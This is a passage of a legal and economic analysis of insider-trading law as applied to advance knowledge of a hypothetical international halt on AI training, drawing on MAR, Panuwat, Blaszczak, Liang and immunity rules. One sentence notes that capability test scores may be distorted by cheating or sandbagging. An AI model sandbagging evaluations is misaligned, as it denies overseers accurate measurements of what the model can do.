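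The provisional finding is more clearly inside information, even though the council may overturn it. The Upper Tribunal gave the example of an oil company whose experts estimate that a new field holds more than a certain number of barrels. Even if the estimate turns out to be wrong six months later, it was inside information, because the company really had made the assessment and had reasonable grounds for it. Likewise, it is a fact that the finding body's staff have concluded that D met the trigger, whatever the council later decides.

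D's reply can be inside information too. If D shows that many of the test tasks had leaked into its training data, the chance of a halt might drop from 60% to 30%. Someone who has seen only the draft would then overestimate the profit from selling C short, while D's lawyers would have a better idea of what C is worth.

After the vote, the terms of the halt may matter as much as the decision itself. A government official who learns that the halt will last six months, or that it will cover D's rivals, knows something that could decide whether P's shares rise or fall. The terms could remain inside information even if news of the vote got out, as could anything important that the finding body redacts from the published version.

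### Clearances, cancelled inquiries and clues

Whether a clearance is inside information depends on how likely investors thought a halt was. If they thought it very unlikely, the clearance would barely move C's shares, and a court could call the effect trivial. If rumours of a halt spread the following week, the same clearance can become inside information, even though nothing has changed at the finding body.

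A failed repeat test works the same way. If investors put the chance at 50% and the result brings it down to 10%, C is worth 97 while its shares still trade at 85. Anyone who knows the result can expect to make 14% by buying.

The FCA's *Inside information*, which advises government departments and other public bodies, recommends considering whether a decision to cancel a course of action could be inside information. The value of knowing early that an inquiry has been cancelled depends largely on whether investors knew about the inquiry. Suppose the finding body drops its inquiry into D and the chance of a halt falls to 5%, which makes C worth 98.5. If the inquiry was secret, C's shares never fell because of it and still trade at 97, so early knowledge of the cancellation is worth only about 1.5%. If the inquiry was public and had driven C down to 85, the same knowledge is worth almost 16%.

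The effect on C's shares also depends on why D cancelled the run. If D abandoned it because its engineers were alarmed, investors in C would take the end of the inquiry as bad news. An official who knows only that the inquiry is over can't tell which way the shares will go, but after Lafonta's case the information can still be precise.

An unexplained inspection is harder to classify. A security guard at one of P's data centres sees the finding body's inspectors arrive and doesn't know why. The visit has happened, but it is unclear whether anyone could draw a conclusion about prices from it. If inspectors visit every developer each quarter, the guard learns almost nothing from it. If they come only after a model has passed a repeat test, and she knows this, she learns nearly as much as she would from seeing the score.

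Several weak clues can add up to a strong one. Imagine a clerk at the finding body who learns that an evaluator has received an urgent request for a rerun, that council members have cancelled their holidays, and that D has suddenly cut its use of P's machines. Say each of these is twice as likely when a halt is coming as when it isn't. The market's 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and each clue doubles the odds:

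$$\frac{1}{9} \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = \frac{8}{9}$$

Odds of 8 to 9 mean a 47% chance of a halt. One clue alone would have raised it only to 18%. The clerk can now expect to make more than 11% by selling C short, although nobody has told her about a test. This calculation assumes that the clues are independent. If a planned emergency drill could explain all three, together they are much weaker evidence of a halt.

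One of the FCA's questions for public bodies is whether a piece of information becomes inside information when combined with other information. The FCA also warns that officials can disclose inside information without stating any facts, by saying something that lets the listener guess it. For example, telling a journalist that a coming announcement is "market sensitive" is likely to start speculation.

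Advance knowledge of the journalist's story might also count. According to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU clarifies conditions justifying disclosure of inside information*, the EU court has held that news of a forthcoming article about a market rumour can be precise, for instance if it includes the journalist's name and the price at which someone will buy the securities. So a person who hears that a well-known reporter is about to publish a detailed rumour of a halt at D may hold inside information, even if she doesn't know whether the rumour is true.

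A tip can still be inside information if it contains mistakes. If an engineer tells a friend that D's model scored 95% when it scored 83%, the friend still learns that the model passed. The Upper Tribunal would count this as inside information as long as the true facts were still recognisable, partly so that insiders couldn't escape the rules by adding a few errors.

### Are capability measurements too noisy to be "precise"?

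An evaluator might object that none of this suits AI, because a capability score is too unreliable to be precise information about anything. If the agreed set contains 100 tasks and D's model completes 83 of them, the standard error is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{100}} \approx 3.8\%$$

The usual 95% confidence interval then runs from about 76% to 90%, so the model's true ability could easily be below the 80% limit. This calculation accounts only for chance variation between tasks, not for cheating, sandbagging or disagreements about what the tasks measure.

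Information only has to be specific to count as "precise" under MAR, even if it isn't statistically exact, and "83 tasks out of 100, against a limit of 80" is specific. D's real ability is uncertain, but so was the size of the oil field in the tribunal's example, where the inside information was the experts' estimate and not the field's true size.

American law reaches the same result in a different way. Matrixx, the maker of a homeopathic remedy called Zicam, had failed to disclose reports of side effects and argued that they couldn't be material because they weren't statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company in 2011, as Pillsbury's *High Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Materiality Test* describes. The justices again looked at the total mix of information, including the source and content of the reports. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects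 Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* explains that even statistically insignificant reports can therefore support a shareholders' lawsuit.

The economics also favour this view, because a test can be wrong more often than right and still be valuable to a trader. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training runs like D's will end in a halt, and the repeat test gives a pass to 90 of those 100 and to 135 of the other 900. Only 90 of the 225 models that pass, or 40%, are heading for a halt, so most of the test's alarms are false. This is the same test that made C worth 88 instead of 97, and someone who sees an alarm early can still expect to make 9%.

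Noise does matter when it is so great that the result hardly changes anyone's estimate. If a pass were only 1.2 times as likely before a halt as otherwise, it would raise the chance of a halt from 10% to just under 12%, and early knowledge of it would be worth about half a percent, which a court might dismiss as trivial. A hunch by an engineer at D that the new model seems dangerous could fail the earlier test of precision because it is too vague.

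These precedents concern mergers, resignations, minerals and medicines, so a judge might see an AI benchmark differently. But the evaluators would find it hard to argue that an investor wouldn't care about a repeat test reliable enough to help stop a training run.

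## Who would break the law by trading on it?

One evening an evaluator learns that D's model has passed the repeat test she ran, and a stranger on a train overhears her talking about it on the phone. The next morning both sell C's shares short. Under EU or British law, both have probably acted illegally. Under American law the evaluator probably has, but the stranger probably hasn't, because he owes no duty to her, to her employer or to D. A federal court in Oklahoma ruled this way in 1984 for Barry Switzer, a football coach who had bought shares after overhearing an executive talk to his wife at a track meet.

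### Deceiving someone, or merely knowing

The United States has no statute specifically against insider trading, as the Congressional Research Service's *Second Circuit Applies Supreme Court Decision to Limit the Reach* (2023) points out. Judges developed the offence from Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a general ban on deception in securities trading, and from Rule 10b-5, written under it by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. To commit the offence, a trader must therefore deceive someone, and keeping quiet counts as deception only if she has a duty to speak.

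Vincent Chiarella worked for a New York printer that prepared takeover documents. The documents left out the companies' names, but he worked them out, bought shares in the targets and made about $30,000. In 1980 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because he had no duty to the shareholders who had sold to him.

Directors and employees owe a duty to their own company's shareholders, so they are liable under the classical theory if they trade its shares on inside information. This theory covers a director of D who sells D's shares, but not one who sells C's, because she owes no duty to C's shareholders.

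Under the misappropriation theory, a trader breaks the law by deceiving the source of the information, so it doesn't matter whose shares the trader buys. James O'Hagan was a lawyer whose firm represented a company planning a takeover. He bought shares and options in the target and made more than $4.3 million. In 1997 the US Supreme Court held that he had deceived his firm and its client by secretly using information they trusted him with. The Court compared this to embezzlement.

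In 1983 the Supreme Court held that a person who receives a tip is liable only if the tipper broke a duty in return for a personal benefit, and the recipient knew or should have known of the breach. The case involved Ray Dirks, a securities analyst who heard from a former officer of the insurer Equity Funding that the company was committing an enormous fraud. Dirks told clients, who sold their shares. He was not liable, because the former officer had wanted to expose the fraud. The benefit need not be money. In *Salman*, the justices held unanimously in 2016 that giving the information to a relative who trades on it is enough. If D's director tips her brother and he sells his shares, both could be liable.

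Under European law, a regulator has to prove far less, with no need to show a duty, a deception or a benefit. Article 8 of the Market Abuse Regulation (MAR) covers people who get inside information through their work or official duties, a seat on the board, a shareholding or a crime. It also covers anyone else who has inside information and knows, or ought to know, that it is inside information. Article 10 separately forbids passing the information on, except in the normal course of a person's work.

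US and European law treat a leak made for reasons of conscience very differently. Imagine that an engineer believes D is hiding its test score and tells a campaigner, who shorts C. In the United States, the campaigner could rely on Dirks v. SEC because the engineer wanted nothing in return. In Europe, the engineer's motive wouldn't help the campaigner.

The two systems also differ over people who decide not to trade. As Michael, Griswold and colleagues explain in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, American law requires a purchase or sale, so holding on to shares generally isn't an offence. Under MAR, cancelling an existing order because of inside information counts as insider dealing. An investor who withdraws a standing order to buy C after hearing about the repeat test may therefore have broken European law without trading.

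MAR applies to securities that trade on European venues, even when both the trader and the trade are outside Europe. Nvidia's shares also trade in Frankfurt, so a sale in New York could fall under the EU rules, although an EU regulator would have trouble punishing someone with no connection to Europe.

### Six people who might know

**An employee of D** who trades D's shares is the simplest case. FindKnowDo's *Biotech Employee Settles SEC Charges for Insider Trading* describes a scientist who learned on an internal video call that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would not approve the company's cancer treatment on time. According to the SEC, the scientist, who settled the case, bought put options, which gain value when a share falls, less than an hour later. An engineer at D who did the same after seeing the model's score would break the law in both systems. She could usually keep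 selling D's shares under a plan she had set up before she had any inside information, but she couldn't set one up afterwards.

**An outside evaluator working inside D** may count as a temporary insider with the same duty to D's shareholders as an employee. If she trades C, an American court would look at what she had promised. Under SEC rules, agreeing to keep information confidential creates a duty, but that agreement may not include a promise not to trade. The investor Mark Cuban sold his stake in an internet company after its chief executive told him in confidence about a coming share sale. A judge dismissed the SEC's case in 2009, ruling that Cuban had agreed only to keep the information confidential. An appeals court revived the case, and a jury cleared him in 2013. An evaluator's contract should therefore forbid both disclosure and trading. Under MAR the contract's wording hardly matters,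 because she learned the result through her work.

**A contractor**, such as a technician who maintains P's machines, is in much the same position as Chiarella. She owes nothing to C's shareholders. But since O'Hagan's case, prosecutors can argue that she deceived her employer, or the customer whose secrets her employer had promised to protect. If she works for herself and nobody has asked her to keep anything confidential, the American case against her is much weaker. MAR again covers her because of her job.

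**A national official** who trades on a draft finding would be liable in Europe for the same reason. In the United States, Congress had to pass a law to remove doubts about officials' duties, and criminal charges are still harder to bring over government secrets than over company secrets. Officials with immunity and officials of foreign governments raise further problems.

**A journalist** may publish a leaked finding but shouldn't trade on it first. In the 1980s a *Wall Street Journal* reporter told traders what a market column would say before it was published. The Supreme Court split evenly on his securities conviction, which left it standing, and unanimously upheld his convictions for mail and wire fraud. The victim was the newspaper, so a freelance reporter with no employer or editor to deceive might escape liability. MAR's rules on disclosures by journalists make allowance for press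 freedom, but not if the journalists or people close to them profit.

**A stranger who infers the halt** from a data centre's falling power use could usually trade on it legally in any jurisdiction. Britain's FCA handbook gives the example of a train passenger who sees a factory on fire and tells a broker to sell its owner's shares. He has used public information, because anyone could have seen the fire. Someone who points a thermal camera at P's cooling towers from a public road is in a similar position, even if the camera is expensive and the analysis difficult.

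American lawyers call this kind of inference a mosaic. Analysts may combine public facts with small pieces of nonpublic information, as long as no single piece is material and no restriction on its use makes the trade improper. This defence may fail if the stranger gets the power readings from a friend at the electricity company, or buys them under a licence that forbids trading on them.

An investment fund might have an AI model read satellite images, power prices and job advertisements. A problem arises if the same model can also open a confidential file that D gave to the fund's lending team. Michael and colleagues know of no reported case of insider trading by or through an AI model. They expect the SEC to look at who gave the model its access and whether the fund had reasonable controls. The fund must have these controls even if nobody trades.

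Real leaks may be less clear-cut than these six cases. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders guess that working inside an AI company is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. They were thinking of safety research, not share prices, and they think outsiders now learn about new capabilities almost as early as staff do. But Buck also mentions hearing good gossip about one company from friends at another, and occasionally what seem to be leaks of important secrets. American prosecutors would have to find a breach of duty and a personal benefit somewhere in such a chain of gossip, and show that the last person in it knew enough about both.

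### Shadow trading and the Panuwat case

Someone with early news of a halt at D may well prefer to trade shares of C instead of D. D could be a private company like OpenAI, and even at a newly listed developer, employees usually have to wait about six months before selling their shares. Trading C on inside news about D would be shadow trading, and *SEC v. Panuwat* was the SEC's first case of it.

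Matthew Panuwat was head of business development at Medivation, a mid-sized company with a successful prostate cancer drug. In the summer of 2016, Sanofi had made a hostile bid for Medivation, which was looking for a buyer it liked better. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023) records that at 12:19 p.m. on 18 August the chief executive emailed Panuwat and twelve colleagues that Pfizer wanted to do a deal that weekend, and that at 12:26 Panuwat started buying call options on Incyte. Call options gain value when the share price rises. Incyte was another mid-sized cancer-drug company and had no part in the deal.

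By 12:59 Panuwat had spent $116,905, and his orders made up 70% to 84% of the day's trading in each of the three Incyte options he bought. Pfizer announced the purchase the following Monday. Incyte's shares rose 7.7% that day, and Panuwat eventually made a profit of $120,031.

Panuwat argued that he had known nothing confidential about Incyte. Judge William Orrick answered that information can be material to more than one company and need not come from the company whose shares are traded. He relied on a "market connection" between the two companies. Analysts had been writing for months that interest in Medivation made Incyte more attractive, since large drugmakers had few similar companies left to buy. The SEC's expert also used event studies to argue that investors would have expected Incyte's shares to react.

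According to Proskauer, the jury could find a breach of duty on any of three grounds: Medivation's insider trading policy, a confidentiality agreement that barred Panuwat from using company secrets for his own benefit, and the general duty of an employee whose employer trusts him with confidential information. After an eight-day trial in spring 2024, the jurors found him liable in little more than two hours.

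Orrick refused a new trial that September and imposed a penalty of $321,197 (Freshfields, *Judge Upholds Jury Verdict in SEC’s First “Shadow Trading” Case*, 2024), three times the $107,066 profit that the SEC (2021) had alleged in its complaint. He did not bar Panuwat from running public companies, and according to Dunshee's *Shadow Trading* (2024), he considered the penalty an appropriate deterrent. With a gain of $120,031, such a trade loses money on average only if the chance of paying the penalty is above 37%. This calculation excludes legal fees and damage to a career, which may well deter people more. The Justice Department brought no criminal charges.

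The chance of getting caught may be low. Miller Canfield quotes the study by Mihir Mehta, David Reeb and Wanli Zhao that drew attention to shadow trading. The study found more informed trading in a firm's business partners and competitors before the firm released private information. It inferred this from market data, so some of the trades could have come from outsiders who guessed well.

#### The appeal

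Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard Panuwat's appeal on 11 June 2026. No ruling had been reported by early December. The main dispute is over the word "including" in Medivation's policy, which banned using inside information to trade the shares of "another publicly traded company, including all significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers or competitors". Panuwat says this list is complete and that Incyte fits none of its categories, because Medivation and Incyte made different drugs for different cancers. Orrick thought "including" introduced only examples.

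Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) describes a divided hearing. Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and thought the wording plainly favoured Panuwat. He also suggested that the case would need a new trial if the jury had been offered even one legally incorrect basis for its verdict. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen thought the verdict could stand despite a faulty instruction if there was any evidence that Medivation and Incyte competed. Akin expects a new trial to be the best result Panuwat can get, because even VanDyke's remarks didn't suggest ending the case outright.

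#### The case against the verdict

*Brief of Amici Curiae Managed Funds Association, Alternative Investment Management Association* (2025), filed by those two groups and the US Chamber of Commerce in support of neither side, argues that a vague "market connection" or "link" between two companies should not be enough to make news about one material to the other. Otherwise, a fund manager with confidential news about one company might be unable to tell in advance which other companies' shares to avoid. The brief argues that courts should instead ask whether the specific information would matter to a reasonable investor in the specific share, and predicts that the answer will rarely be yes.

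Others think the theory makes liability depend too much on companies' own policies. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading* cites Kayla Kershen's argument that these policies vary so widely that liability based on them will be unfair. Two employees could make the same trade after reading the same news, and only the one whose employer had a broader policy would be liable. J.W. Verret and Gregory Lawrence object that the theory discourages insiders from trading in their own industry, even though such trades help make prices accurate.

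Grewal (2024), then the SEC's enforcement director, denied that the case was novel, calling it "insider trading, pure and simple" in *Statement on Jury’s Verdict in Trial of Matthew Panuwat*. He has a point, since O'Hagan, like Panuwat, had no connection to the company whose shares he bought. But O'Hagan's secret was about that company, which was the takeover target, whereas the email Panuwat read was about a deal that didn't involve Incyte.

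#### What the case means for C

A trade in C on news about D would be easier to condemn than Panuwat's. D buys C's chips, and a halt could directly reduce D's orders, whereas Medivation and Incyte did no business with each other. After the chipmakers' losses on 14 September, the SEC could also cite plenty of analysts' comments linking a slowdown to chip sales. If D's policy has the same list as Medivation's, C and P are suppliers and a rival developer is a competitor, so all three are covered even on Panuwat's reading. The disputed word would matter for a trade in one of the software companies that would gain from a halt, because such a company is on the list only if it competes with D or does business with it.

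A trader could avoid the misappropriation theory by telling the source of the information that she plans to trade on it. The Supreme Court said in O'Hagan that there is then no deception. An engineer who told D that she was about to short C might lose her job, but she wouldn't have deceived D. She would also have to tell anyone else to whom she owed a duty over the same information, such as the finding body.

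It is even harder to see whom D itself would deceive. If D owns the test score, it can arguably use it to short C, much as a company planning a takeover may buy some of the target's shares before announcing its bid. D's position would be worse if it traded on a draft finding that the finding body had given it in confidence. In Europe, neither the engineer nor D could rely on these arguments, because both would know something about C that the market doesn't.

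In any event, prosecutors may not pursue such cases vigorously. Michael and colleagues note that some people expect the current SEC to be less interested in novel theories like shadow trading.

### What trading policies say about other companies

Medivation's insider trading policy has become a warning to companies and their staff. In the policy, as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Takeaways for In-House Counsel from the SEC's "Shadow Insider Trading" Action*, Medivation told employees that using inside information to profit from other companies' shares was illegal. The SEC then used the policy against one of them. Thompson Coburn's *Shadow trading verdict a reminder for companies to review insider trading policies* (2024) describes the policy as broadly drafted.

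Freshfields notes that some companies may ban shadow trading outright, others may list exactly which trades are forbidden, and others may leave it out of their policies. The SEC doesn't prescribe what the policies contain. Leaving shadow trading out gives employees more freedom and a better defence, but shareholders might later ask why the company let staff profit from its secrets. The defence is also incomplete, because Orrick held that an employee's general duty exists independently of any written policy. When VanDyke asked the SEC's lawyer whether the duty or the policy should prevail in a conflict, the lawyer replied that the court didn't need to decide.

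The same question affects investors in private AI companies. A fund considering a large investment in a developer may see unpublished test results after agreeing not to trade on them. Such agreements generally cover the companies the information is about. If D's agreement with a fund restricts only D's securities, the trade associations' brief implies that the fund may short C, because it has broken no promise and deceived nobody. OpenAI is still raising money privately, so this gap could matter well before any halt.

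Listed companies in the United States have to file their insider trading policies with their annual reports. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia already do. Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company should be due in early 2027 and will show whether its staff may trade in chipmakers and cloud providers. OpenAI does not have to file its policy while it remains private.

Government evaluators have clearer rules than private ones such as METR, whose staff may know more about a developer's next model than most of the developer's own employees. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute are civil servants, and their code forbids them to use official information to further their private interests. Federal ethics rules forbid staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to use nonpublic information in financial transactions. Neither set of rules names particular companies, so both should apply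 whichever company's shares are traded. Bets on prediction markets come under a different US law, the Commodity Exchange Act. Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* describes a recent case against a Google employee that involves this act.

### Is a government secret property?

Besides using Rule 10b-5, prosecutors in the United States can charge wire fraud or a separate securities fraud offense that Congress added to the criminal code in 2002. For a few years, these charges had a large advantage in Manhattan's federal courts because prosecutors didn't have to prove that a tipper received a personal benefit. But wire fraud requires a scheme to take money or property, and the government's secret plans may be neither.

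David Blaszczak was a consultant to hedge funds who had worked at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs America's largest public health insurance programmes. A contact at CMS told him about planned changes to its payment rates for certain treatments. He passed the information to partners at the hedge fund Deerfield, which traded on it. A jury acquitted Blaszczak, his contact and two of the partners of the charges under Rule 10b-5, but convicted each of them on at least one other charge.

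They appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wall Street, and argued that a planned regulation isn't property. In 2019 the court rejected that argument by two votes to one. It compared the agency to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose unpublished columns the Supreme Court had treated as property in the reporter's case.

The next year, the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the fraud convictions of New Jersey officials who had closed two lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge to punish a mayor for refusing to support the governor's re-election. It did so because the officials had abused regulatory power but had not set out to take property. The Court then told the Second Circuit to reconsider Blaszczak's case, and by that time even the government agreed that the convictions for fraud and for converting government property could not stand.

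In December 2022 the Second Circuit held, again with one judge dissenting, that CMS's plans were regulatory and not property. A leak can destroy the value of information that a newspaper earns money from, but CMS lost no money and could still decide whether to adopt its regulation. Proskauer's *Second Circuit Questions Use of Criminal Insider-Trading Statute* (2022) reports that two of the judges separately warned about prosecutions without proof of a personal benefit.

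For a halt finding, the distinction would depend on whose secret the defendant used. D's test score is commercial information that D has paid to produce, so an engineer who sells it to a hedge fund could still face a wire fraud charge. The same may be true of a private evaluator's report. A government's plan to enforce a halt looks much more like the CMS regulation. A draft finding that quotes D's score contains both kinds of information, and prosecutors would presumably argue that the official had taken D's property along with the government's plan. The Second Circuit had no reason to decide that question.

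Rule 10b-5 remains available because it punishes deception and doesn't require the government to lose property. Under the STOCK Act of 2012, members of Congress, their staff and federal employees owe the government and citizens a duty of trust and confidence over the inside information they get through their jobs. An American official who reads a draft finding and shorts C has broken this duty. The Act also requires members of Congress and many senior officials to report share trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days, though a halt finding might already be widely known by then.

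The remaining gap in the law involves tips. If an official tells a consultant about a coming halt and gets nothing in return, not even the satisfaction of making a gift to a friend, Rule 10b-5 may not apply. Since 2022, the fraud statutes may not apply either.

### The chemist who traded on drug approvals

Cheng Yi Liang is the closest real example of a technical official who made money from findings. He had been a chemist at the FDA since 1996, and his job gave him access to an internal database that tracked applications for new drugs. The FDA's decision on a drug can make a small company's shares soar or collapse, much as D's shares would react to a halt.

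The SEC sued him in March 2011. According to its complaint, he had traded ahead of at least 27 announcements about 19 companies over almost five years, buying before good news and selling short before bad news. He gained or avoided losing more than $3.6 million, or about $133,000 per announcement. He used seven brokerage accounts, none in his own name, and one belonged to his 84-year-old mother in China.

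Liang pleaded guilty that October to securities fraud and to making false statements. He had made the false statements on his financial disclosure forms, where he hid the trading income from the FDA. In March 2012 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, and he had to give up almost $3.8 million. Congress passed the STOCK Act the same month.

Liang could spread his trades over 27 announcements, so no single trade had to be large enough to attract attention. An official at a finding body might see only one or two halts in her career and would be tempted to bet much more on each, which would make the trade easier to spot. But she would also have more shares to hide it in, because FDA decisions mostly affect the company that makes the drug, while a halt would also affect chipmakers, cloud providers and rival developers.

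## Do the rules reach international officials and governments?

Liang worked for an American agency and had no immunity from American prosecutors. Staff at the finding body might have some immunity because they would work for an international organisation. Governments are a separate problem because several would hear of a halt before investors did, and some own shares in chipmakers or AI developers.

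### What immunity covers

The finding body's founding treaty would have to specify what immunity its people have, and the drafters would probably adapt an existing text. The United Nations (1946) adopted the usual model, the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. It makes ordinary UN officials immune from legal process for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. The secretary-general and assistant secretaries-general also have diplomatic immunity, which blocks criminal prosecution in the host country even for private acts. Outside experts on a mission, who would probably include visiting evaluators, have immunity for official acts, and nobody may arrest them during the mission.

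An evaluator who shorts C for her own profit isn't doing her job, so immunity for official acts probably wouldn't protect her. The nearest ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-3/20* (2021). Prosecutors in Latvia had charged the governor of its central bank with taking two bribes connected with the supervision of a bank. He had immunity for official acts because he also sat on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB). The judges held that fraud, corruption and money laundering can never be part of an EU official's duties. When conduct is plainly private, prosecutors can proceed without asking the ECB to waive immunity. The ruling doesn't mention insider dealing, but the same reasoning should apply to it.

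A leak is harder to classify than a trade because immunity covers spoken words and many officials brief delegates as part of their work. If an official tells a delegate over lunch that the council will vote against D, and the delegate's brother then shorts C, the official can argue that the conversation was official business.

The head of the organisation has a lot of influence over that argument. In 1999 the International Court of Justice considered the case of Param Cumaraswamy, a UN expert on judicial independence whom Malaysian companies had sued for defamation over a magazine interview. The UN secretary-general had said that Cumaraswamy gave the interview as part of his mission. The court held that national judges must presume such a statement correct and may reject it only for the most compelling reasons.

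The UN secretary-general can waive an official's immunity, and must do so when the immunity would impede justice and waiving it wouldn't harm the UN's interests. In August 2005 Kofi Annan lifted the immunity of Alexander Yakovlev, a UN procurement officer, who pleaded guilty the same day to fraud and money laundering. The head of a body that issues findings on AI capability might be slower to waive immunity, because a trial could cast doubt on the finding.

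If nobody waives immunity, the convention requires the UN to provide another way to settle disputes involving the official. A member state that disagrees with the UN about the convention can also have the question put to the International Court of Justice, whose opinion both sides must accept. In Cumaraswamy's case, the opinion came more than two years after the first lawsuit.

Council members have a separate immunity because they represent governments. Under the UN convention, a delegate's own government decides whether to waive this immunity and has the same duty not to let it impede justice. The immunity does not apply in the delegate's own country, so that country's government is best placed to punish a delegate for trading on the vote, though it might have wanted the information for itself.

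### An official in Vienna with a Singapore account

Suppose the finding body is based in Vienna, under an agreement copied from Austria's agreement with the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA (1957). An analyst there reads the provisional finding against D. She sells short 10,000 of C's New York shares at $97 through a broker in Singapore, then buys them back at $70 after the halt, making $270,000.

In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the US Supreme Court limited the reach of American securities fraud law. Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued it in New York over false figures from its American subsidiary. The Court rejected their claim, holding that Section 10(b) covers only trades in securities listed on American exchanges and domestic trades in other securities. C's shares are listed in New York, so Section 10(b) covers the analyst's trade even though she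 never left Vienna. The SEC would argue that she deceived the finding body, which had trusted her with the draft.

She could complicate the case by using a contract for difference, a private bet with the Singapore broker on C's price. No exchange lists the contract, and she would be making it abroad. In similar cases, the SEC has argued that the broker covers its risk by trading the real shares in New York, and a federal judge in Manhattan accepted that argument at an early stage of one case in 2011. Within a month of *Morrison*, Congress also passed a law to let the SEC and prosecutors pursue foreign conduct with a foreseeable and substantial effect in the United States.

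European law is broader, since MAR applies wherever the trader is. Article 2 of *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* covers securities that trade on EU venues, as well as other instruments, including contracts for difference, whose prices affect or depend on the prices of those securities. So even if C's shares trade only in New York, MAR could cover her sale if a European exchange lists a certificate that tracks them.

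Britain's version of the Market Abuse Regulation (MAR), in *Article 2 Scope*, covers securities that trade in the UK, Gibraltar or the EU. British law could therefore apply to an official in Vienna if the security is listed in Frankfurt. HSF Kramer's *Extra-territorial scope of MAR* (2016) reports that the British regulator had already taken action against people and firms for market abuse committed outside the EU. It would have little reason to lead a case like the Vienna example, however.

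What Austria can do depends on the analyst's rank. Under the IAEA agreement, junior officials have immunity only for official acts, while those at grade P-5 (a senior professional grade) and above have diplomatic immunity. If she is a P-5, Austria can't prosecute her while she holds the post unless the finding body waives her immunity. Austria could expel her for abusing her right of residence, and once she left the job her immunity would cover only official acts. Her diplomatic status in Vienna wouldn't protect her in the United States, where a 1945 statute gives officials of designated international organisations immunity for official acts only.

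The analyst would be hard to investigate, but the SEC has handled a similar case before. *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Public Disclosure* (Thomsen, 2008) describes the purchase of $15 million of Dow Jones shares before News Corp's takeover offer became public. A Hong Kong businessman, tipped off by a Dow Jones director, had bought the shares through an account in the names of his daughter and son-in-law. Hong Kong's regulator helped the SEC trace the trade to him and the director. Both settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the businessman gave up his $8.1 million profit and paid an equal penalty. Singapore's regulator could similarly help by identifying the analyst as the account's owner.

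Proving what she knew would be harder. The IAEA's archives are inviolable, and Austrian officials may not enter its headquarters on official business without the director general's consent. If the body that produced the finding had the same protection, investigators could not get the log showing that the analyst opened the draft unless the body handed it over. The colleagues who discussed the draft with her could also claim immunity, since those conversations were official. Even if she had no immunity for the trade, she might escape liability because nobody could prove she had seen the finding.

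### May a government trade on what it is told?

Suppose a member state learns of the finding in confidence, and its sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) holds $10 billion of C's shares. If the fund sells at $97 before a halt takes the price to $70, it avoids a loss of about $2.8 billion. The actual saving would be smaller, because such a large sale would push the price down.

Governments commonly own stakes in AI companies through sovereign wealth funds. These funds manage more than $13 trillion, according to the Fordham International Law Journal's *Sovereign Wealth Funds and the Limits of Global Regulation*. Norway's fund owns shares in Nvidia, and funds belonging to Qatar and Singapore invested in Anthropic before it went public.

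MAR exempts some trading by governments. A central bank, for example, has to be able to buy bonds before it announces a change of policy, even though it knows something that other investors don't. Britain's version of the exemption, *Exemption for monetary and public debt management activities and climate policy activities*, covers trading in pursuit of monetary, exchange-rate or public debt policy. Farming, fisheries and climate policy also have exemptions, but AI policy has none. Selling C's shares to protect a state's savings serves none of the exempt purposes, and officials who trade for themselves get no exemption. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) also exempts certain foreign central banks and debt offices, but only for monetary, exchange-rate and debt policy.

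The FCA says the ban on insider dealing applies to government departments and public bodies as well as their staff. So a British department that sold C's shares because of a draft finding would, in principle, break the law. A foreign state's fund has no obvious exemption either, but a European regulator that tried to fine a foreign state would first have to overcome that state's immunity.

American officials have claimed similar powers over foreign funds. In *The Rise of Sovereign Business* (2007), Cox, then chairman of the SEC, said that such funds have no immunity from American courts for their commercial activity in the United States. But the SEC would still have to show that the fund deceived someone. If a state had promised to keep the finding confidential and not to trade on it, selling C would deceive the finding body. If the agreement covered neither confidentiality nor trading, the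 state could argue that it had broken no duty. Cox also worried about information that governments collect through spies, and called its unchecked use "the ultimate insider trading tool".

The US Commerce Department could probably sell the government's shares in the chipmaker Intel after a confidential briefing without breaking Rule 10b-5. The government agreed in August 2025 to take about 10% of Intel, paying with $8.9 billion in grants that it had already awarded or promised. Commerce negotiated that deal and also issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models, so it would probably be among the first to hear of a halt. The Securities Exchange Act exempts executive departments, and their officials acting in the course of duty, from any provision that doesn't specifically name them, and Section 10(b) doesn't. An official who sold her own shares would have no such protection.

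The closest thing to a general rule is in the Santiago Principles, a voluntary code with no penalties that sovereign wealth funds drew up in 2008. Under the code, funds should not seek or take advantage of privileged information from their governments when they compete with private investors.

Nobody knows how often states trade on secrets. In *When Governments Trade on Secrets*, published in The American Spectator, former State Department analyst Joshua Yaphe recalls asking every Gulf expert he knew about it. Many assumed it happened, but none had heard of a case. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that states don't do it, because investigators would need help from the government they suspect. Thomsen told a congressional commission that the SEC had received "less than optimal cooperation" when foreign governments had an interest in a case.

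Public filings wouldn't expose such a sale quickly either. American rules require large investment managers to list their holdings only once a quarter, and investors have to report their stake in a particular company only if they own more than 5% of it. A fund with 2% of C could sell on Monday and reveal it months after the halt.

### What officials may own

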